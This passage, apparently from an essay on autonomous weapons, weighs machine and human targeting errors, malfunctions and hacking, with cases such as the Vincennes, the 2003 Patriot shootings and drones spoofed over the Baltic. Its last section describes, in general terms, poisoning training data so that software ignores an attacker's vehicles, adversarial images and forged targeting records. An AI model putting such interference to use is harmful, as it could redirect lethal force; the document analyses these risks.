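Letting a target go can be irreversible too, because a fighter who escapes may kill three people the next day. War differs here from the death penalty, which many people oppose because courts make mistakes and the state can keep a convicted murderer in prison instead. An army often has no such safe alternative for an enemy it has not captured.

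A strike can't be undone, which is a good reason to delay when little would be lost by waiting. But the same reason applies equally to a rifle shot or an artillery shell, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

### Why armies rarely know their error rates

An officer on the street can usually find out within minutes whether a facial recognition alert was right. After a strike, the person who could have proved who he was may be dead, and the army that made the mistake is responsible for recording it. If the army counts every man it kills as a fighter, its recorded error rate will be zero.

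Even when good records exist, the first account can be badly wrong. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. An American admiral initially said that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the later investigation found it had been climbing inside the corridor. Investigators could establish this because the ship had recorded its sensor data, whereas a strike on a house rarely leaves such a clear record of who was inside.

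Armies can test recognition software in advance, but the results may not hold elsewhere, even within the same war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used a general-purpose image model to sort vehicles in three videos from Ukraine into types such as military trucks and self-propelled artillery. The model was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. Someone who had tested it only on the first two would have expected about 85% on the third. However, the model had no special training for the task, and confusing two kinds of military vehicle might not make an attack unlawful.

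A larger test also produced low scores. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The best detector scored 29.3% on average precision, a measure that rewards finding people and vehicles, outlining them, and not reporting things that are not there. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air.

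These scores are not error rates, since some detectors lost marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the outline, which would hardly matter to someone attacking the tank. Detectors trained on military footage would probably do much better. Armies may already have them, but they seldom publish test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much better those detectors are. Liezenga and colleagues add that what counts as "reasonable performance" in military use is an open question.

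A system's own confidence score is not a reliable substitute for p, because the same score can mean different things in different conditions. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, blurred, pixelated and otherwise degraded ordinary photographs, then ran one person detector on all of them. The threshold that best balanced missed people against false alarms was about 0.27 for clear pictures and about 0.05 for pixelated ones. An operator who kept the threshold for clear pictures would probably miss many people in poor ones.

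Becker and colleagues also built software that estimates from a single image how well the detector is working and adjusts the threshold. A weapon could carry similar software. But the adjustment raised the detector's average score only from 0.64 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and even the ideal threshold for each condition would have given 0.66. Changing the threshold could not have fixed most of the remaining errors.

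Radar has a similar problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that when radar reflections from the sea change, a detector may still give wrong results high confidence scores. A commander who took a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance that the detection was right could then fire too readily.

In unfamiliar conditions, a system may miss its targets rather than attack the wrong thing. *SULAND v2* (2026) describes tests of software that detects landmines in images from drones and ground robots. In new surroundings, many of the detectors missed a large share of the mines, while the share of their reports that were correct fell less. A weapon that failed in this way would tend to miss enemies rather than kill civilians. An army has to test a weapon in the conditions where it will be used to find out which kind of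 failure to expect.

### When the right label changes

A police watchlist relies on faces, which change little from day to day, but a person's legal status in war can change within seconds. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack only while he does so, and a soldier who surrenders becomes protected at once. A system can therefore identify someone correctly and still target a person whom the army may not lawfully attack.

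The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks that critics exaggerate this difficulty. In his view the law depends mostly on things an attacker can see. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier can surrender with one of a few recognised gestures, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag. A civilian who fires at troops or delivers ammunition to the front line loses protection whatever his motive. Heller sees much of this as object recognition, which machines are good at.

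Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes the opposite case, arguing that machines may miss tone of voice, facial expressions and other cues that help people judge a threat. In discussing police use, it adds that someone facing an armed machine may not know how to behave, so the machine might misread fear as a threat.

Heller is persuasive about uniformed armies, but less so about a man carrying a box along a road near the front. The law treats delivering ammunition as a visible act, but the attacker may see only the box, so he needs to know where the man came from and what else people on that road have been carrying. However, an artillery officer several miles away cannot hear anyone's tone of voice either, so some of the cues that Human Rights Watch values are missing from much modern war.

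Enemies also try to make identification harder. If fighters take off their uniforms and mix with civilians, a weapon that can still identify them by appearance may mistake civilians for fighters. Heller replies that fighters have used this trick for centuries because it works on people. He admits there is no obvious way to compare how well people and machines detect it. Disguise also makes old test results less useful, because enemies can change how they look after learning what the software detects.

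### People also kill by mistake

The strongest reply to the argument from error is that the alternative to a machine is a frightened, tired or angry human being. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots may eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is surer of its target. It can also combine more information in a few seconds than a person can, and its decisions are not affected by anger or fear. Arkin expects robots to be imperfect but to cause fewer civilian deaths.

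He supports this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported needlessly damaging civilians' property or hitting or kicking a civilian, and those with high anger levels were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. When the survey asked whether they would turn in a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent person, about 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say yes. The survey shows that a comparison has to include the harm people do on purpose, which better identification would not prevent, but it did not measure how often troops shot the wrong people.

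Machines would remove some of that harm, but anger could still influence how an army uses them. A vengeful commander could set a low threshold or accept more civilian deaths, and the weapon would carry out his choice, where a soldier might refuse. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that soldiers and police sometimes commit terrible abuses, but stresses that many people uphold others' rights every day.

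Arkin also uses the example of Iran Air 655. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. An operator had reported that the plane was an F-14 fighter after briefly picking up a code that Iranian F-14s used, which may have come from another aircraft. Others reported that the plane was descending, and several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded only a code of the type civilian planes use, and it showed the airliner at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing when the first missile left the ship.

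The investigators thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. They described one crew member's reports as "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack makes new information fit that expectation. They concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

The formula roughly shows how sure he needed to be. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark. If shooting down a real attacker would have saved 37 lives and shooting down an airliner would have killed 290 people, he needed to be about 89% sure. He may well have felt that sure, although an officer had called out that the plane might be a commercial flight. But his confidence was a poor guide to the real probability, as a detector's score is in bad weather.

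The case is strong evidence that people can be wrong while a machine's data are right, but weaker evidence that an autonomous weapon would have held its fire. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official report contradicts them. Endorsing it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The system supplied accurate readings, which the crew had to interpret.

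The chairman also argued that the F-14 report probably made no difference. Without it, he said, the crew would still have classed the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile", because it was flying towards the ship from a military airfield and did not answer warnings. He had an interest in defending the captain, but if he was right, a weapon programmed with the same rule might also have fired, even without fear or fatigue. A weapon that defends a ship also could not always hold fire as long as Arkin's robot, because it has a crew to protect. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby American warship, correctly judged that the plane was no threat, partly because his ship had detected no radar signals from it.

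*We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), a more recent account by Ray Ramos published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, shows how several sources can mislead a capable soldier at once. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

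Ramos thinks AI might have prevented the mistake by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or at high altitude, but he still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where he believes machines can compute but cannot judge. A sceptic could reply that his own judgment failed in that same setting.

But both incidents support giving people better information at least as much as they support taking people out of the decision. The Vincennes's captain needed to be told clearly that the plane was climbing. After the inquiry, the chairman recommended looking into a display that would show "ascending" or "descending" beside an aircraft. Arkin's examples of human failure support letting machines decide alone only if a machine alone would also do better than a person advised by a good machine.

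### What a fair comparison would need

Heller believes it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. His evidence includes a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with nearly 95% accuracy, about as well as people. But a system's accuracy on clear pictures of shirts is a poor guide to how well it would do on smoky footage of people who do not want an army to recognise them. Arkin is more cautious. He lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining" and writes that it is too early to know whether his project will succeed.

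Whether an autonomous weapon is an improvement also depends on what it is compared with. Outperforming an average soldier is easier than outperforming a competent and conscientious one, the standard some critics use. Depending on the attack, the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon is a careful soldier, an artillery barrage, or no attack at all. A drone that makes fewer mistakes than artillery could still add to civilian deaths if the army would otherwise not have attacked.

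The argument from error depends on how well the machines perform, and several critics accept that better performance could change their conclusion. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, the UN investigator who warned about these weapons in 2013, as writing that states might even be obliged to use machines that followed the law better than people do.

To find out whether machines follow the law better than soldiers do, researchers would have to give the same realistic scenes to soldiers working alone, soldiers advised by software, and software working alone. The researchers would need to know the true status of everyone in each scene, and the scenes would need to include wounded soldiers, people surrendering, fighters in civilian clothes and civilians carrying rifles. The soldiers should be as tired and hurried as in combat, and an opposing team should be free to change its disguises between rounds.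 The results would have to count both wrongful attacks and missed enemies, since a system that never fires makes no wrongful attacks.

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one person in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a single mistake, assuming its errors are independent of each other. If the army ran those trials in a desert by day, it would need thousands more to show that the weapon was safe in a city at night.

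Casualty records could not easily replace the experiment. Armies have mostly used autonomous weapons away from civilians and sent soldiers into cities, so even an error-prone weapon could have a better record than a careful platoon. A useful comparison would match attacks by place, type of target and number of civilians nearby, and use investigators from outside the army to establish who died.

No army appears to have published a comparison of either kind. The figures that put human analysts well ahead of Maven are among the few direct comparisons, but they are old and concern objects in images, not decisions to attack. Some evidence about people comes from Kahn and colleagues, who asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. In practice rounds with no time pressure, the cadets were right 77% of the time, while young members of the public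 with some university education were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The cadets were new to the task and would presumably improve with training, but even without hurry or danger they fell well short of the 90% needed under the formula when the harm from a mistake is nine times the benefit.

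## Malfunction: how far a fault can spread before someone stops it

A weapon could outperform every soldier in such tests and still malfunction when an army uses it. An error is a wrong output from a system that is working as built, as when face-matching software gives a high score to two men who look alike. A malfunction is a departure from what the designers and operators intended, as when an engineer mistypes the threshold in an update and the same software starts flagging every tenth passer-by. Testers can estimate an error rate in advance, at least in principle, but a malfunction may never appear in a test and then recur in use until someone stops it.

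### The damage done before a person steps in

Paul Scharre, who had earlier worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, analysed this danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He assumes that a weapon can normally do its job lawfully, and defines its "damage potential" as the damage it could do after it fails and before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive each attack is, how quickly the weapon can attack again, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. The same reasoning applies to recognition errors and hacking, which Scharre counts as failures along with malfunctions.

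He compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars with the same sensor and software, and supposes that the software starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for radars. A crew fires the HARM, an American missile, at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit one wrong object at most, after which the crew can stop firing. The Harpy also has a single warhead, but it searches a wide area for hours, so it is more likely to find something it mistakes for a radar. A reusable drone that needs a person's approval before each shot gives that person a chance to notice the fault every time. Without that approval step, a reusable drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

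The number of wrong attacks is roughly the number of faulty weapons multiplied by the time before someone stops them, divided by the time between each weapon's attacks. One weapon that makes a wrong attack every five minutes will make three if someone stops it after 15 minutes. Twenty weapons with the same fault will make 60 in the same time. The table gives other hypothetical examples.

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks by one faulty weapon | Wrong attacks by twenty |
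|---|---|---|
| A supervisor stops it after 15 minutes | 3 | 60 |
| No radio link, eight missiles each | 8 | 160 |
| No radio link, one warhead each | 1 | 20 |
| An officer approves each attack and notices the fault after the first | 1 | 1 to 20, depending on how fast officers warn each other |

With single-use drones like those in Ukraine, the damage depends mostly on how many an army launches before it discovers the fault.

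Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry "a qualitatively different degree of risk" from similar weapons that need a person's approval. He analyzes only differences in amount, though his wording suggests a difference in kind. He makes a good case that removing the person from a given weapon increases its damage potential, but a small autonomous drone may still have far less damage potential than a crewed bomber.

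### Why copies fail together

Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers and nearly crashed when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The engineers knew about the date line but had not discovered in testing how crossing it would affect the software. All eight aircraft failed because they ran the same program and met the same condition.

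Suppose that each of twenty weapons has a 1% chance of developing a fault on any given day, and that a faulty weapon makes three wrong attacks. If the faults are independent, the weapons make an average of 0.6 wrong attacks a day, and practically never 60 on the same day. If the weapons share every fault, the average is still 0.6, but there are 60 wrong attacks on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99. Identical software therefore concentrates wrong attacks, even if it doesn't cause more of them overall, and 60 in a quarter of an hour could destroy a friendly unit or start a war. But once engineers understand a shared fault, one correction can repair every copy.

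Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is true of slips such as misreading a map, but less true of mistakes that come from shared training, orders or data, as happened with two American missile batteries in Iraq.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

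On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classed the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class covered missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower in Iraq. The computer applied the criteria it had, so this part of the accident was an error rather than a malfunction.

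The accident also involved a malfunction. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly did not reply to the battery's signal, probably because it had lost power, and the plane's crew did not know it had failed. The battery could not try another code because nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to trust the system, which encouraged automation bias, and they approved the shot. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

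Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired. The Patriot missile found no ballistic missile to hit. Its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

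According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military's official summary instead stated that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken White's jet for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch. Each report made the other crews more confident. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in the official one, several crews provided much less protection than independent checks would have.

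The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But the Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board wanted operators to have more control and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system, which had often performed poorly in exercises.

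The shootings stopped after the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Scharre thinks that a fully autonomous Patriot, with nobody able to halt it, could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. This is plausible, since a Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16 in the days after the Tornado's loss, and the pilot destroyed the radar. But people contained the problem only after about ten days and a second accident, and their first precaution contributed to White's death. Withdrawing the authority to fire was also risky. Hawley writes that it left the Patriot unable to fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

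### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during a training exercise at Lohatla. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) that eight guns had stood in a row, 20 metres apart, with an experienced safety officer in charge. The crews had set the guns to manual and clamped the barrels. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung to the left and sprayed the other crews with 15 to 20 shots in under a second. In *Software acquitted* (2008), Engelbrecht puts it at eight shells in two seconds. Either way, the safety officer had almost no time to react.

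An official inquiry found that a link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008) that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. Engelbrecht reported that the inquiry and the police had both ruled out negligence and a software fault. Richard Young, who runs a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence, saying the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops that should have kept the gun from turning so far.

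The accident illustrates why supervision alone cannot contain a fast enough fault, though it reveals little about autonomous weapons in particular because the gun did not select its targets. It also illustrates a difference between hardware and software. Ten guns had damaged pins, but only one swung round that morning, and a warning from the manufacturer might have led the army to inspect the rest in time. Identical copies of a program do not wear out one by one like this, because any fault in the code is present in all of them.

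### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

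His main example, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Another valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

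Accidents like this are called "normal" because they result from the system's structure, though they can still be rare. Even a rare accident becomes likely with enough opportunities. The Defense Science Board thought that the Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful launch, two million observations would give an 86% chance of at least one.

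One reply to Perrow is that some organisations run dangerous systems very safely. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 no submarine certified under the programme had been lost. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such discipline to all their autonomous weapons. Still, the Navy's record shows that accidents can be made less frequent, even if they are inevitable.

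Jeffrey Ding makes a different objection in *Machine Failing* (2024), arguing that many military software accidents have a predictable cause: contractors write programs without enough advice from the people who will use them. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot failed to intercept it. The Patriot's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists had found the fault before it killed anyone, so the accident was not predictable only in hindsight, as almost any accident is. They had even written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. Perrow's theory fits White's death better, since that required a false track, an ambiguous order and a firing mode to combine.

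### When the other side's machines respond

Damage may continue after faulty weapons stop if they have provoked an enemy, a possibility that the calculation of wrong attacks leaves out. Suppose two navies send armed drone boats into the same strait during a crisis, and each boat automatically returns fire. A faulty sensor on one boat wrongly reports an incoming shot, and the boat fires. The other side's boats fire back, and the rest of the first side's boats join in. A single malfunction has started a battle in which every later shot follows the rules that each navy programmed. Scharre warns that a country which sends autonomous weapons on patrol before a war may be delegating to them the decision to start one.

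He draws an analogy with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an American share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Investigators have disputed the cause, but automated trading programs at least made the fall worse by reacting to one another. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices drop too fast. Warring countries have no exchange to impose a halt, though they could agree on limits in advance.

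A person can sometimes pause long enough to catch a fault. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov's judgment is a strong argument for keeping people in such decisions, but another officer might have followed the rules and reported an attack. People can also escalate a crisis by mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Machines clearly leave less time to catch an error. Petrov had minutes to think, while the drone boats could exchange fire before an officer had read the first alert.

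### A faulty update to police cameras

Scharre's analysis also applies to facial recognition. Suppose a faulty update makes the software wrongly flag one face in every 100. If 20 police vans each scan 10,000 faces that day, they will produce about 2,000 false alerts, but an alert leads to a stop only if an officer acts on it. The Met's cameras normally produce six or seven alerts per 10,000 faces, so officers at each van would soon notice a hundred, most of them with pictures that did not match. The fault would probably cause some needless stops and waste the officers' day.

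A less obvious fault could spread much further, because an officer's check can contain only the faults the officer can see. If an update attached the wrong criminal records to the right faces, alerts would arrive at the usual rate and each picture would match the person stopped. An officer who checked the record would find a reason for an arrest. Every force using the same database could make wrongful arrests for weeks, until enough people protested or a court noticed the error.

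The same is true in case B. If a faulty update added 1,000 innocent people to a target list, officers who examined independent evidence might catch the problem after a few names, but officers who reviewed names as quickly as the Lavender source described might approve them all.

The unstaffed turnstile shares case C's weakness, because a bad update could lock thousands of people out of their offices before anyone intervened. The argument from malfunction therefore applies to delegating decisions to machines in general, but it is stronger against weapons because each wrong action can kill.

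### Whether the safeguards carry over

Armies can test weapons more thoroughly, but testing rarely finds every fault. Scharre cites industry figures of 15 to 50 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous checking can cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest rate about 2,000 mistakes would remain, though most might be harmless. Better tools have probably lowered these rates. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the military certify AI weapons before it awards a contract, because oversight is hard to improve once a weapon is in service. Certification would address the kind of fault Ding describes, but would do less about combinations no one has thought of.

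Limits on area and time work even against unforeseen faults. A drone with fuel for ten minutes cannot search for two hours, whatever is wrong with its software. But the limit has to be independent of the fault. If the targeting program also runs the timer, one bug could disable both. Similarly, a single tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011.

Designers can also make a weapon deactivate itself when it loses contact with its operator. This would suit a drone on peacetime patrol, but it would defeat the purpose of the drone in case C, which is meant to attack without a radio link.

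Defenders of autonomy can also point to experience with automatic air and missile defences, which at least 30 countries had by 2016. Hawley accepts the need for them but thinks human supervision is a weak safeguard, because operators cannot stay alert through hours of inactivity and then take over in seconds. Scharre notes that crews are close enough to disable these weapons physically. The Patriot, one of these systems, still killed three people.

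A drone that searches a town with a learned classifier has no crew beside it to switch it off. It may also be hard to tell whether it has malfunctioned, because nobody specified what the classifier should do with every object it might see. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers identified patterns resembling static as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The classifiers were working as trained, but no designer had intended that result. A ship's crew will notice if its gun fires at empty sky, but the operators of a drone that is out of contact may not find out that it has attacked a delivery van until after they have launched ten more.

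The long record of automatic defences is therefore weak evidence that such drones would be safe, and testing may miss the conditions that cause them to fail. Strict limits on use transfer to drones much better than that record does, because they do not depend on understanding the classifier. An army that launches five drones for ten minutes, instead of fifty for two hours, limits the damage from faults it has not found, but it also gives up much of the reach and numbers that made autonomy attractive.

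## Hacking and deception: what an attacker gains from each system

A malfunction happens by chance, but an attacker can choose the moment, the place and the victim. A fault that would occur by accident once in a million flights is a minor danger, but an enemy who knows how to trigger it may be able to do so on every flight. The Department of Defense lists cyber-attacks, jamming and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, separates cybersecurity from the safety risks inherent in AI. That separation makes sense because a system that passes every test for accidental failure may still fail under deliberate attack.

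Those who see weapons as a special case argue that a hacked surveillance system leaks or falsifies information, while a hacked weapon gives the attacker force they did not have to build. An attacker who takes control of an armed drone can hurt people directly, which is not possible with even a million stolen face images.

### Four kinds of interference

The attacker's gains depend on the kind of interference as well as on the system.

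| Interference | What an attacker gains against a police face system | What an attacker gains against an armed system |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Copies of stored faces, live video, or the power to add and delete watchlist entries | The power to choose a target, or to keep the weapon from firing |
| Corrupting training data | Software that never matches a particular face, or wrongly flags one group of people | Software that ignores the attacker's vehicles, or treats a protected object as a target |
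| Deceiving sensors | A wanted person who passes unrecognised, or passes for someone else | A weapon that hits a decoy, or something its owner would have spared |
| Cutting or faking communications and navigation | Cameras that send no alerts, or alerts that send officers to the wrong place | A weapon that misses, comes down somewhere else, or never receives an order to stop |

Many of the gains in the last column are defensive. An enemy who hides his tanks from a drone protects them but does not acquire any force. The argument about borrowed force applies only when the attacker can redirect a strike, which is usually harder than making one fail.

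Corrupted training data can affect police and armies through the same supplier. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for UNIDIR, Kerstin Vignard points out that armed forces get much of their software and hardware from private companies, and that any of it may contain deliberately planted weaknesses. If a police force and an army bought the same compromised software, the police might miss a fugitive and the army an approaching truck.

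### Leaks that help someone else to kill

Companies that handle pictures of faces lose control of them quite often, and people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. In August 2026 a researcher found more than nine million user images in a database that ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service, had set up wrongly, so nobody needed to break in to reach them, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*. A month later another company, IDScan, confirmed a breach after someone offered 170 million identity documents for sale, as McConvey (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*.

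How much a thief could steal from a police force depends on what data the force keeps. London's Metropolitan Police deletes the data of passers-by who do not match, so a thief who broke into one of its camera vans would find little beyond that day's watchlist. A thief who broke into the Police National Database could take much more.

If a foreign government stole such a database and compared it with footage from its own streets, it might find an exile who had come home under a false name, or an informant whom the police had once photographed. The government would still have to send someone to arrest or kill them. But a government that hunts dissidents already has people to do that, and the victim was safe only because the government did not know where to look, so in this case the stolen information is as deadly as a stolen weapon.

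Hacked cameras have already helped armies find their enemies. The Israeli news site Walla (2026) reported that hackers broke into more than 250 security cameras in Israel within a year, possibly in an Iranian spying operation. Israel's cyber directorate confirmed that one of them, in a chicken coop in the north, had exposed the movements of security forces. The farmer discovered that the camera's language settings had changed to Arabic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*.

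A state's own security cameras can endanger it. Srivastava and Miller (2026) reported in the Financial Times that Russian security services had to shut down parts of a surveillance system. The cameras were meant to protect Russia's leaders, and the services switched them off after Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to a summary in NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026). The services apparently feared that an enemy could use the cameras to find those leaders.

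In all these cases the attacker still needs his own missile or gunman. That limits a government, which has both, less than a small group with a few skilled programmers and no weapons. Hacking a weapon can make an armed enemy more dangerous, as hacking cameras does, but it can also arm someone who had no weapons. The argument about borrowed force is correct on this point, although a leak can do more than the argument assumes.

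### Borrowing the police, or an air force

An attacker can also use a facial recognition system to send armed police after a person of his choice, even though the system itself has no weapons. Suppose a hacker adds a teacher's face to a watchlist, with a false note that he is armed and has threatened to shoot police officers. The next morning a camera correctly recognises the teacher, and armed police surround him outside his school. Hoaxers already do much the same by telephone when they report an invented hostage-taking at someone's address.

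The teacher's main protection is that the hacker does not control the officers. They can see that the teacher is carrying a pile of exercise books, order him to stop and check who he is. They might still shoot him if he reached into his bag, since they have read the false note and expect a gun. But he would die only if someone at the scene also made a mistake.

The same false entry would be far more dangerous on a list of proposed targets. Vignard warns that attackers could manipulate military decision-support software such as Project Maven. The officer in case B can reject a false name, but usually sees only the evidence in the file. A competent forger would make that evidence look convincing. The outdated record of the school in Minab got through every check. A forged record might well have done so too, which would have let someone with write access to the targeting database use American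 missiles without hacking them.

An attacker can therefore borrow force in cases A, B and C. The cases differ in how many people the attacker has to fool and how much those people can find out for themselves. The teacher would meet officers who can look at him and ask questions. The only human check for a man on a strike list is an officer with a file, and there is none for the people in the path of a compromised drone.

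### Drones over the Baltic

The clearest recent example of redirected force involves drones whose targets people had chosen. On 7 May 2026 a Ukrainian drone exploded at an oil depot in Latvia, a NATO member. Twelve days later a Romanian F-16 shot down another drone, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Lithuania's explanation that Ukraine had sent the drones to attack refineries and ports in Russia, and that Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad had pushed them off course with counterfeit satellite signals.

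Spoofing gives a drone a false position, so it may fly in the wrong direction without detecting the error, whereas jamming leaves it unable to work out where it is. Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres.

If Lithuania is right, Russia only had to send a signal to divert armed drones that Ukraine had built and launched. Russia also gained politically, because every stray drone makes it harder for Ukraine's neighbours to support its attacks. It is less clear whether Russia can choose where the drones land. Steering one into a particular depot would take much finer control than pushing it off course, and a stray drone could hit a depot by chance.

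More autonomy might have prevented some of this. A drone that navigates by stored pictures of the terrain, like those in Zaporizhzhia, does not need satellite signals. Software that recognised refineries might also have kept a lost drone from diving on something else, but the same software could equally have led it to attack a similar installation in the wrong country.

### Deceiving image recognition

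Researchers have known for about a decade that small changes to a picture can make software misclassify it. Vignard's example is a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. The attacker changes as little as possible so that a person sees nothing wrong. Researchers call the altered picture an "adversarial sample".

A change that fools software in one digital picture may fail on a real truck, which a drone films from several angles and through dust. But an enemy may not need such a precise change. The 2026 tests of person and landmine detectors showed that poor pictures or unfamiliar surroundings can make software miss things. Those tests did not involve deliberate deception, but smoke, paint or an unusual load on a truck could have a similar effect.

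Human review helps only when the deception produces an alert for someone to check. If someone fools a street camera into flagging an innocent woman, an officer who compares the two pictures can see the mistake. If a wanted man fools the camera into ignoring him, there is no alert to review. The same applies to weapons. In case B, an officer looking at a clear picture may notice that the supposed missile launcher is a bus, but he will probably never see the launchers that the software missed. Removing the officer, as in case C, therefore makes it easier for an enemy to redirect a strike but hardly any easier to hide.

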